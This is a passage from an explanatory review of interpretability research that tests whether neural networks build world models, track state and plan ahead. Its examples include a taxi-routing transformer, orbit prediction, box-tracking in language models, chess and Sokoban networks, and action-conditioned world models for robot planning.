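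This happens mainly on trips unlike those in training. The trips used to draw the map had a median distance of 32 moves, compared with 9 in training. The position signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such situations made up 0.1 percent of situations on training-like routes and 5.4 percent on the longer trips, but accounted for 57.4 percent of the illegal moves. Forced detours create similar situations, because the least likely legal move usually leads away from the destination.

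This account also fits the 2024 team's check with random errors, which ruled out a good map with errors scattered evenly over its routes, but not a good map on which the taxi is sometimes in the wrong place.

The researchers ran the compression test on 146 pairs of histories, and 94 pairs failed. In every pair, the network's activations identified the correct shared intersection at the end of both histories. The contradictions arose later, during long continuations. When the researchers kept the histories fixed and moved the destination from at most 4 moves away to more than 60, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

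If lost positions caused the failures, restoring the position should cure them. The researchers added the direction for the true intersection after every move:

| Test | Without help | With the true position added |
|---|---|---|
| Long trips with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Trips that succeed despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The improvement supports the explanation, but much of the failure remains. Either the added signal was too crude to restore the position fully, or the failure also has another cause.

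The two studies agree about how the network behaves, and they conflict only if "recovering the map" means the same thing in both. The 2024 measures test whether the continuations a network allows fit one world, and those of the random-walk network do not. The 2026 edits test whether that network contains and uses a map, and it does. The first result matters more for deciding whether to let the network drive, because an illegal turn is just as bad when the network has a good map. But bad routes don't show that the network learned a bad map.

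The behavioural test did rank the networks correctly. In the network trained on shortest routes, only 14.9 percent of intersections had position edits that worked in more than half of the scenes. A trained probe could read the position from that network's activations with 92.3 percent accuracy, but edits based on the probe's directions worked less often than edits based on averages. This is another case where a network's activations contain a fact that has little effect on its output.

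A good compression score can mislead as well. Early in training, one small taxi network scored 0.40 even though only 1.8 percent of its trips stayed on real streets. Its continuations after the two histories agreed because they contained the same mistakes.

### Orbits without forces

The way a network learns a new task can also reveal its world model. If a network has organised its data by state, then after further training on a few examples of the task, known as fine-tuning, it should extend them to other cases in the same state. A network's tendency to extend examples in one way rather than another is called its inductive bias. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a test on this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. It is similar to the adaptation test for animals, since the network has to apply what it has already learned to a new task.

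They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, even for solar systems it had not met. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this a simple function of the state:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. For our own solar system, the researchers supplied the true force at 1 percent of the points, and the network predicted the force at the remaining points poorly. They then fine-tuned the network on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance.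 The search found the correct law every time when it was run on the answers of a simple predictor that had learned from the same examples but received the true masses, positions and velocities.

The orbits may not contain all the information the task needs. A heavy planet and a light one follow the same path around a much heavier sun, so no network could work out the planet's mass, m₂, from the path. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to vary within a system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, but the formula was still wrong.

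Liu and colleagues repeated parts of the work in 2026 and found a different cause. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and before training the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the tokens' vectors with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. The force depends on distance, which a network with such a poor map of space can hardly compute. The 2025 team had tried continuous coordinates, but they worked less well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up from one prediction to the next. When they added noise to the training data, continuous coordinates worked better than tokens.

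Once that was fixed, what the network learned depended on how much of the past it could use. Over short intervals, Newton's equations give the next position from the last two. A network that could use a long history learned to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. When the researchers limited it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of force. So transformers can represent forces, but here they did so only after people who knew the physics had prevented them from fitting an ellipse.

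A network that fits ellipses would fail a test for Newton's model, even though it has a compact and accurate model of orbits. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reject only the world model that a researcher names in advance. However, the five unrelated formulas suggest that the original network had no single law of force to apply in the new task, whatever it used to predict orbits.

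The team ran a similar test on Othello. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. The network should give the same label to different move sequences that reach the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.703 for this and 0.624 for telling different boards apart, while an untrained copy scored 0.708 and 0.843. Training on games had apparently not given the transformer a tendency to organise new tasks by board. It had still learned something useful about the board. After fine-tuning to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for the untrained copy.

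The network was especially likely to confuse boards that had the same legal next moves. Vafa and colleagues infer that it recovers only enough of the board to work out which moves are legal. Such boards may also resemble each other in other ways, which could account for some of the confusion. Beckmann and colleagues found a related pattern in the taxi network, which represents intersections with the same legal moves by similar directions. That network also has a detailed map, and the grouping helps it. If it loses track of the taxi, it is likely to confuse two intersections where the same turns are legal. In a smaller taxi network they followed through training, the legal moves became readable well before the individual intersections did. Grouping by legal moves may therefore be an early stage of learning a map, and some networks may stop there.

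### Grouping histories by their futures

Compression and distinction are both tests of whether a network groups histories correctly. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) extend this grouping to worlds that involve chance. Their practical aim is to build simulated environments that need little computation, so that AI agents can be tested in them before release. The title refers to the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment, in which a computer feeds a brain signals that the brain can't tell from real sensations.

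An agent interacts with the world only through its actions and their outcomes. Rosas and colleagues define the agent's interface as the probabilities of outcomes given every possible series of actions. They define a world model as any set of hidden states that reproduces this interface. Many different models reproduce the same interface, and the agent cannot tell them apart, however intelligent it is. A simulation for testing a simple robot can therefore leave out distant continents and quantum effects.

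The crudest world model uses the whole history as its state. It never forgets anything, so it always has what it needs to give the right probabilities. To shrink it, one merges any two histories, h and h′, for which

P(future outcomes | h, future actions) = P(future outcomes | h′, future actions)

for every possible series of future actions. The groups that remain are the states of a model called the ε-transducer. Every world model whose state an agent could work out from its own past reduces to this one. Rosas and colleagues also describe models that can be smaller still, but these use "quasi-probabilities", which may be negative, and their states are harder to interpret.

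If each action has only one possible result and the only outcome is whether a move is valid, this grouping is the one in the Myhill–Nerode theorem. In the small town, driving east and then south belongs in the same group as driving south and then east. All histories fall into 12 groups, one for each intersection. A compression error splits a group, and a distinction error merges two groups.

The smallest model doesn't need a state for everything that exists. If the town had an identical twin across a river with no bridge, the model would still have 12 states, because no series of moves could reveal which town the taxi was in. Likewise, an observer who sees only the paths of light planets around a heavy sun doesn't need the planets' masses, and for that observer Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces are equally good models. Asking for forces adds an outcome to the interface, so the model must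 then give different states to some histories that previously shared one.

A network whose behaviour fits the world perfectly must therefore respond as if it grouped histories in this way. It does not have to contain the groups as states, because it could behave the same way by using a lookup table or by recomputing the state from all past moves. The taxi network does neither, but we could not have learned this from its routes alone. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the record of past positions from its activations and left the past moves in place, its accuracy in locating the taxi fell from 99.8 to 14.8 percent. When they kept only the last six positions, its accuracy was 91.7 percent.

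## Checking how a network updates its state and looks ahead

The taxi network locates the taxi mainly from a record of its recent positions, which suggests that it updates its state as the trip goes on. Another network could answer equally well by processing the moves only when it needed a prediction. A correct answer also doesn't show whether a network worked out any future states before choosing its move. Whether a network updates its state and whether it looks ahead are separate questions, because a network can have a forward model without using it to plan, and a chess network given the current board can look ahead without having tracked the earlier moves.

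### Three changes to two boxes

Suppose a language model reads that Box 1 holds an apple and Box 2 holds a peach. The text then describes three changes and ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete.

An incremental tracker updates its record of what each box contains after every change. A last-moment aggregator stores each change separately and combines them only when it reaches the question.

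| Text | Incremental tracker holds | Last-moment aggregator holds |
|---|---|---|
| The apple is in Box 1, the peach is in Box 2 | Box 1: apple. Box 2: peach | Apple in 1, peach in 2 |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | Box 1: apple, watch. Box 2: peach | The same notes, plus "watch into 1" |
| Remove the apple from Box 1 | Box 1: watch. Box 2: peach | The same notes, plus "apple removed from 1" |
| Move the peach from Box 2 to Box 1 | Box 1: watch, peach. Box 2: empty | The same notes, plus "peach out of 2, into 1" |
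| Box 1 contains the | Reads off watch and peach | Collects apple, watch and peach, then drops apple |

Both answers are right, but a researcher could tell the tracker from the aggregator by examining their activations after the second change. The tracker's activations would already represent that Box 1 contains only a watch. The aggregator's would contain the information needed to work this out, but not the result.

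### Gathering the facts at the end

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for this difference in texts with seven boxes and 100 possible objects. They trained linear probes on the activations of CodeLlama-13B, a model specialised for code, at the final "the" before the answer. One set of probes predicted which box each object was in. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. Another set predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the question, and was right almost 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

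Tang and colleagues also probed the sentences that described the changes, in case the model had tracked all the boxes and discarded most of them once it reached the question. They could not read the updated contents of the affected boxes there either. They also found no evidence that the model ran through the changes layer by layer at the last word, since earlier layers did not encode earlier contents of the box. Linear probes can miss a state, so changing the model's activations gives better evidence.

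The team replaced the outputs of individual attention heads to trace how the model finds an object placed in a box. Heads in early layers link the object to the box number in the same sentence. When the question names a box, other heads match its number to the earlier mention and pass on the object's position in the text, but not its identity. Heads in later layers then attend to that position and raise the probability of the object named there. The process resembles searching a page for "Box 1" and copying the nearby noun.

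Removals need another mechanism, because the search would also find the removed object. Tang and colleagues found that the model tags the object as removed, which makes it less likely than the other objects to appear in the answer. Probes could detect the removal at two places in the sentence, the object's name and the box number. But the removed object returned to the model's answers only when the researchers erased the signal at the object's name. The model therefore uses a tag that isn't linked to any box. This causes no errors in the standard test, because there is only one of each object.

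The finding implies that the model will leave out objects that are still there whenever the box matters. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such situations and counted how often this happened:

| Situation | Right answer | Left out by CodeLlama-13B | Left out by Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. "Remove the hat from Box 0." What is in Box 3? | The hat is still there | 84% | 49% |
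| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. "Remove the pill from Box 0." What is in Box 3? | A pill is still there | 56% | 27% |
| "Remove the peach in Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0." What is in Box 0? | The peach | 62% | 1% |

The hat is the weakest of these cases because a human reader might also suspect that the writer meant Box 3, a doubt that doesn't arise with the pills. Cancelling the tag in CodeLlama brought the missing object back in 66 percent of the failures with the hat and 73 percent of those with the pill, which supports the explanation. It worked in only 24 percent of the failures with the peach, where the model also has to register that the second instruction came after the first. Cancelling a tag does not provide that information. The larger model almost never failed with the peach, so it must let a later "put" override an earlier removal, though it still often confuses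 one box with another.

### Combining changes in pairs

Transformers can also process changes in parallel without this kind of error. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025), the task is to follow objects through a series of shuffles. Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC. Shuffle x swaps the first two cups and shuffle y swaps the last two. Someone performs x, y, x and y. An incremental tracker would go through

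ABC → BAC → BCA → CBA → CAB

Each step needs the result of the one before, so a transformer that worked this way would need roughly one layer per shuffle. But it can combine the shuffles in pairs instead. Performing x and then y moves the first cup to the end of the row, whatever the starting order. The last two shuffles are also x and y, so they do the same. The transformer can combine the shuffles in both pairs at the same time, then combine the two results in a second round. Moving the first cup to the end twice turns ABC into BCA and then CAB. Each round doubles the number of shuffles covered, so 100 shuffles take seven rounds instead of 100. Computer scientists call this method an associative scan.

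Li and colleagues trained language models, most with 160 million parameters, on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. To find out how a trained model worked, they changed the first shuffle in a sequence and then restored the original activations for the opening stretch of the sequence, one layer at a time. If the model combines shuffles in pairs, information about the first shuffle should move towards the end of the sequence in jumps that double in length at each layer. The stretch they had to restore should then grow at the same rate, and it did. Consistent with this, they could also use probes to read the state for sequences about twice as long at each further layer. They found no sign of step-by-step updating.

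Some of the models combined this method with a shortcut. Any given arrangement of the cups can be reached only by an odd number of swaps or only by an even number. The example uses four swaps, so the final order must be one of the three, out of six, that are an even number of swaps away from ABC (ABC, BCA and CAB). In their early layers, these models worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, and they worked out the rest by combining shuffles. They generally did worse on long sequences than models without the shortcut. Models of the same design could end up with either method, even when only the order of the training data differed. Li and colleagues caution that a model using either method would show the patterns they looked for in that method, but that the patterns do not prove a model uses it.

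Tang and colleagues suspect that the models in the box study track state less because the text names every object that changes, so the models can look the changes up. The training also differed. The shuffling models had to give the order of the objects after every shuffle, which rewards keeping the state up to date. Ordinary text doesn't require a language model to list the contents of seven boxes after each sentence. It is still unknown whether language models ever combine changes in pairs when they read natural text.

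### Whether a parallel method is a transition model

Neither method produces the successive states in order, so a researcher would find little trace of them in the activations. This wouldn't rule out a transition model, which doesn't have to compute changes one at a time.

If the shuffling models work as they appear to, they have a general rule for updating the state. In the notation F(state, action), they merge several actions into one and then apply it to the state. For example, combining the shuffles x and y gives a single shuffle that applies to any arrangement. It turns ABC into BCA, and it would turn CBA into BAC. The models also gave correct answers for sequences outside their training data, at least up to about the length they had trained on.

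The removal tag fails this standard. "Remove the hat from Box 0" should change the world if the hat is in Box 0 and leave it unchanged if the hat is in Box 3. CodeLlama's tag has the same effect either way because, like the inhibition in the singing cricket, it depends on the action and not on the state. It gives the right answers only in worlds where each object exists once and no instruction is mistaken.

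Researchers can test for a transition model by applying the same event to different states, as the text with two pills does, and by changing the order of a fixed set of events. A network that passes both tests for many events at least behaves like a transition model, even if it does all the computation at the last word.

### Correct answers and written records

Ordinary tests of tracking rarely include such cases. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) compared language models with 48 people on short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place. A model's accuracy was the share of stories in which it gave the right final location a higher probability than a wrong one. People averaged 79.3 percent on the equivalent task. In the Pythia family, accuracy rose from 53.5 percent at 70 million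 parameters to 89.6 percent at 12 billion, and it reached the human level at 410 million. The models did about as well when the objects had invented names, so learned associations between objects and places (milk and fridge, for example) cannot explain the results.

As the stories gained more objects, places and moves, people's accuracy fell from 89 to 76 percent, while two models with about 70 billion parameters stayed close to perfect. This does not show that the models keep a better running record, because every question was about where one object ended up, and a model might answer by finding the last passage that moves that object. People had limited time and apparently answered from memory, whereas a transformer can attend to every word of the story while it answers. The study shows that quite small models can do the task, but it did not examine how they do it.

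Developers can make updating visible by building a system that writes down its state. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026), language-model agents moved objects between rooms, found their way through locked doors or chained software tools. After each action, the agent revised a written description of the world, which the researchers compared with the true state. They examined failed runs near the level of difficulty where success collapsed. In 71 to 78 percent of those runs, the description stopped matching the world before the agent first attempted an impossible action, usually two steps before. In nearly all the others, both happened at the same step. The agents chose their actions by reading the description, so errors in updating probably caused many of the failures. The designers required the agents to update step by step, so the result does not show what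 a language model does internally when nobody asks for a record.

### What counts as looking ahead

A probe can predict a network's later outputs even when the network did not plan them. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a task that needs no planning even though a probe could predict many of the model's future outputs. They set two conditions for planning in a language model. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation must cause it to choose earlier words that lead up to the later one.

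To count as looking ahead, a network must represent a future item early in its activations, and changing this representation must change the network's present choice to suit the new item. Many cases meet only the first condition. After "The capital of Texas", for example, a language model may already represent "Austin", and erasing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin" later. But this doesn't meet the second condition, because the next word, "is", would be a good choice whatever the capital was.

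A learned association with later outcomes could still meet both conditions. For example, changing the expected visits in a successor representation would change the agent's choice, even though the agent never follows the links between states. A chess network might similarly have learned that a rook tends to end up on a certain square after a certain arrangement of pieces.

When a network looks ahead, the future it represents depends on the steps that lead there. If one of those steps is blocked, the network should immediately represent a different future and change its choice accordingly. A network that has only learned to associate a situation with its usual future should keep representing that future until it is trained further. The block has to be unlike anything in the training data, because a network can also learn associations that include familiar obstacles. The case for look-ahead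 is stronger if the represented future improves when the network has more time to compute, or if researchers can find the mechanism in its weights that gets from one step to the next.

### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. Given a position, the network rates every legal move in a single pass. It is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine the activations for each square separately.

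Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, where Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They call the rook's move the third move because they count both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, it should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight's move.

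To test this, they made a small change to each position, such as adding a piece, that greatly altered the network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker version's. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. At the tenth layer, copying the activations for the destination of the third move lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the destination of the first move, copying the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50 percent to 37 percent.

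A further experiment makes it less likely that these figures simply reflect h4's importance in the current position. Some of the network's attention heads follow the moves of one type of piece. A "rook head", for example, links squares that a rook could travel between. The researchers blocked information from leaving the destination of the third move, but only in the heads for the piece that would arrive there. In 60 percent of the puzzles tested, the log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking it in the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use the moves a rook could make from a square that no rook has reached yet.

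A probe could also identify the third move's destination with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on an untrained network. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead and followed only the best line of play, so they could not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions or whether it compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves, though this varies greatly with the position.

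The network may find a winning line but play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move each layer would choose if the later layers contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, so the network was still looking ahead. The winning move involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move in 68.3 percent.

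Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most positions. When they adjusted the activations to counter this preference, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. A wrong move is therefore poor evidence that a network did not look ahead. A test of a future move's influence that counts only changes in the network's final choice would also miss look-ahead that raises the probability of the right move without making it the most probable move.

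### Paths in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error. The network has no built-in planning procedure or model of the game. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

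For each square, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict which way the network would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. Together, these predictions make up a plan. The probes did far better than equivalent probes trained on the raw board. When the researchers made the network wait for five moves before acting, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation, the plans became steadily more accurate. If the network were just looking up a stored association, there would be no obvious reason for more computation to improve the plans.

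Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long route, where the network normally took the short one. At squares on the short route they added the direction for "never", and at the start of the long route they added the direction for the first step along it. They counted a success only when the network went on to solve the level by the long route:

| Layer edited | Player's route, probe directions | Player's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
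|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions did surprisingly well in some layers, and their success varied widely from one set to another. This makes the 56.2 percent figure rather weak evidence, but the third-layer results are clear. Bush and colleagues also describe cases in which walls appeared or disappeared during a level and the network changed its plan in response. This is the right kind of test for distinguishing look-ahead from association, but they give only individual examples, without a success rate.

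The mechanism provides stronger evidence. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the weights of a network with the same design and found that it stores its plans in sets of activations called path channels. Each channel is a grid with one number per square, and a high number in a "right" channel means that the network will push a box right from that square. The network updates the grids with kernels, small sets of weights that it applies in the same way at every square.

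In a simplified example, a box stands on square 2 of a corridor and its target is square 5, so the box must move right from squares 2, 3 and 4. The "right" channel first becomes active at square 2, where the box is, and at square 4, next to the target. The kernels then extend the path by one square from each end, and the two ends meet at square 3. If there is a wall on square 4, the channel becomes negative there. The same kernels carry the negative value back to squares 3 and 2, which cancels the path so that another route can replace it.

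The kernels encode where a push takes a box, and their negative values rule out impossible pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a transition model. Because the same weights apply everywhere on the board, the mechanism can work on layouts outside the training data. The network trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level when the researchers strengthened the kernels by a factor of 1.4, which it could not have done with a stored association between familiar boards and their solutions.

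The team also checked that the network depends on these channels. Clearing the stored values of all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Clearing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3 percent, while clearing the 37 channels that are not path channels reduced it by only 10.5 percent. Editing the path channels for the player's own movement changed the next move as intended in 53.2 percent of cases, compared with 20.7 percent for edits based on a probe. The probes also gave weight to channels that merely tended to be active at the same time, which helped the probes predict moves, but editing those channels did not help change the moves.

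### Planned words in language models

Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task uses unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs information about a word it has not yet produced. All the models did well when the right article was "a", which is far more common. When the right article was "an", only the largest model was right more than 80 percent of the time, and the two smallest never chose "an".

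The researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's computation into features, each ideally responding to one concept. Just before the model produced "a" or "an", they found features for the word that would follow the article, such as "accountant". Setting these features to zero made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where a model had failed to choose it. Neither edit had much effect when the right article was "a", presumably because the models choose "a" by default.

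The "accountant" features push the output towards "an" partly through other features, including some for saying "a" or "an". When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits while holding the model's other features fixed, the effects were much weaker.

This meets both of their conditions for planning, but it involves hardly any look-ahead in the Sokoban sense. "Handles financial records" brings up "accountant" by association, and "accountant" brings up "an". The model doesn't have to work out a series of states to get from the first phrase to "an". A language model can plan a word in this sense without a transition model of anything.

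Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a feature for "rabbit" controlled both the rhyme at the end of a line and the words that led up to it. They gave the Qwen models 985 opening lines to complete, and the largest model found a proper rhyme about 60 percent of the time. When they replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for a different sound, the larger models ended the second line on the new rhyme in up to about 40 percent of cases, which shows that the models hold a rhyme in advance and use it.

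The wording before the rhyme also changed, so the researchers tested whether the new wording prepared for the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the original line and from the edited one, then had the model finish both while steering it towards the new sound. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line. The models seem to write most of the line without planning for the rhyme, which they retrieve only near the end.

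The models showed some signs of planning a few words ahead. In the largest model, a feature for "night" could become active before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers added such features to a model's activations while it continued a simple story, it sometimes wrote a whole phrase that led up to the word, and larger models did so more often. But few continuations contained the word, made sense and also led up to it. Planning improved with size throughout the study, so these mostly negative results from models of up to 14 billion parameters are weak evidence about much larger ones.

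## Checking whether predictions depend on actions in the right way

Researchers had to search the taxi and Sokoban networks for a transition model that nobody had designed. Engineers also train networks directly to compute F(state, action) and call these networks world models. Although these networks take the action as an input, their predictions may depend on it incorrectly or not at all.

### Encoders, predictors and decoders

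An action-conditioned world model usually begins with an encoder, which turns an observation such as a camera image into a shorter list of numbers called the latent state. A predictor takes the latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. Some systems add a decoder, which turns a latent state back into an image. To plan, a program runs many sequences of actions through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted end state is closest to the goal.

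Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) used all three parts. Their encoder compressed each frame of a video game, and a recurrent network, which carries activations over from one step to the next, predicted the next compressed frame from the current one and the player's action. A much smaller network, the controller, chose the actions. In one experiment, they trained the controller entirely inside the predictor's version of a game in which monsters throw fireballs, then moved it to the real game. In early attempts, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing but didn't work in the real game. Any planner can run into this problem, because it searches for actions with good predicted results and so tends to find actions whose predicted results are better than their real ones.

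Many recent systems leave out the decoder and measure prediction error between latent states. This allows a trivial solution called collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same latent state, so the predictor is always right. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a network trained on prediction error alone. A planner using that network to push a T-shaped block into position succeeded 2 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for random actions.

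### A low error with little use of the action

Preventing collapse does not solve the whole problem, because most of the next state is often the same as the current one. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is in a corridor 10 metres long and moves 5 centimetres east or west at each step. If it is equally likely to be anywhere in the corridor, always guessing the middle gives an average squared error of 1,000²/12, or about 83,333 square centimetres. A predictor that ignores the action and assumes that the robot stays where it is has a squared error of only 25, so

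R² = 1 − 25/83,333 = 0.9997

Other predictors, also invented, can be better or worse for planning with almost the same score:

| Predictor | Predicted move for "east" | R² for next position | R² for change in position | Planner picks the correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 cm east | 1 | 1 | Always |
| Weak | 1 cm east | 0.9998 | 0.36 | Always |
| Ignores the action | None | 0.9997 | 0 | Half the time, by chance |
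| Reversed | 1 cm west | 0.9996 | −0.44 | Never |

The reversed predictor would steer the robot away from its charger every time. Scoring the predicted change in position reveals the error, because a predictor then gets no credit for reproducing the robot's starting position.

Even this score can mislead if the state determines the recorded actions. Suppose the charger is in the middle of the corridor, and whoever recorded the data always drove the robot towards it. A predictor could then ignore the action and always be right by predicting a move east in the western half and a move west in the eastern half. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car model. When a light turns green, the car in the next lane sets off too, so the model may learn to accelerate in response to that car.

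A predictor can be simple even if it takes the action as an input. It is trained to match what followed the recorded actions, and a rule such as "things stay as they are" or "the robot does what it usually does here" may match almost as well as a model of what actions do.

### Swapping the action

The simplest check is to keep the state fixed, change the action and compare the predicted outcomes with the real ones. In the western half of the corridor, the predictor that learned the driver's habit still predicts a move east when the action is "west", so it is wrong by 10 centimetres. The tester should also measure the distance between the predictions for "east" and "west". The real outcomes are 10 centimetres apart, but the weak predictor puts them 2 centimetres apart and the habitual one predicts the same place for both.

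This is close to Webb's scaling test for insects. Swapping the action requires a simulator, or a robot that someone can return to the same state, because recorded data do not show what a different action would have done. If the system has no decoder, the tester can encode the real outcome and compare it with the predicted latent state. A small difference between two predictions is then hard to interpret, because the encoder may have discarded whatever the action changed.

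### Searching for a wrong action with a lower error

A few swaps might miss the actions that would mislead a planner. Wang and colleagues search for those actions. They took the idea from the self-tickling experiments, where a delay between a movement and the touch it caused made the touch harder to predict. For each recorded step, they keep the state and the outcome fixed and treat the action as adjustable:

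E(a) = |P(z, a) − z′|²

Here z is the latent state before the action, z′ is the latent state that followed, and P(z, a) is the latent state predicted for action a. If the world is deterministic and the latent state holds everything relevant, a perfect predictor has zero error for the recorded action. Another action can also have zero error, for example if both push the robot against the same wall, but none can have a lower error.

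To find an action that does beat it, the researchers calculate how E changes with small changes in the action. They then take one step of fixed length in the direction that lowers E fastest and run the new action in the simulator from the same starting state.

The weak predictor shows why such an action matters. Suppose the robot can take longer steps, and the predictor always predicts a fifth of the real movement. In the recording, a 5-centimetre step took the robot from 500 to 505. The predictor gives 501, so E is 16. For a 25-centimetre step from 500, it gives 505, so E is zero, but the robot would actually reach 525. A planner with 505 as its goal would choose the longer step and overshoot by 20 centimetres.

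Wang and colleagues applied the search to two existing designs, LeWorldModel and SMWM, which prevent collapse in different ways. SMWM prevents it by training another small network to work out the action from two successive latent states. This encourages the encoder to keep information about the action, but it doesn't ensure that the predictor uses that information properly. Across 10,000 recorded steps in each of four simulated tasks, the search found wrong actions with lower errors for both designs. These were less frequent further from the recorded action, but in several cases still common at the longest distance tested. When the researchers ran 1,000 of these actions for each design, task and distance, the average outcome differed from the recorded one, and the difference grew with distance.

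The existence of such actions is only weak evidence that a model is bad. A predictor that is slightly wrong about a step can usually reduce its error by shifting the action a little, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Chance has a similar effect. If a wheel slips and a 5-centimetre command moves the robot only 4 centimetres, even a perfect predictor's prediction for a 4-centimetre command will match the outcome better. A larger change in the action would also be expected to change the outcome more. An engineer would care about how often a wrong action gives a lower prediction error than the right one, and how far it misses the goal.

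### A penalty for favouring the wrong action

The remedy, Action-Consequence Alignment or ACA, adds a penalty during training:

penalty = max(0, average of [E(recorded action) − E(alternative)])

The average covers a batch of training examples, and the alternative for each example is the action the search finds. Training therefore discourages the predictor from fitting outcomes better with the alternative actions than with the actions that produced them. The penalty needs no extra data from the environment.

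These are the percentages of attempts in which a planner reached its goal. The strict versions of two tasks exclude easy successes.

| Predictor | Two rooms, strict | Two-joint arm | Pushing a block | Moving a cube, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, random actions | 2.2 | 14.0 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| LeWorldModel | 73.8 | 67.0 | 81.0 | 30.8 |
| LeWorldModel with ACA | 79.4 | 72.0 | 83.2 | 34.0 |
| SMWM | 82.0 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 66.2 |
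| SMWM with ACA | 95.8 | 71.4 | 84.4 | 72.4 |

Every average improved, though some gains are small. Repeating the planning with different random choices typically changed the results by 2 to 4 points, so the gains for pushing a block could be due to chance. The researchers did not repeat the training, so the results might vary more than this. They also chose ACA's two settings separately for each task, while the original designs kept their published settings.

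Another experiment supports the idea behind the search. With only 5 percent of the training data, SMWM succeeded at the strict cube task 24.0 percent of the time. Comparing the recorded action with a random nearby one raised the success rate to 25.6 percent, while comparing it with the action found by the search raised the rate to 36.4 percent. The search can also direct data collection. When the researchers ran the favoured wrong actions in the simulator and added the real outcomes to the training data, planning improved more than with the same number of random nearby actions.

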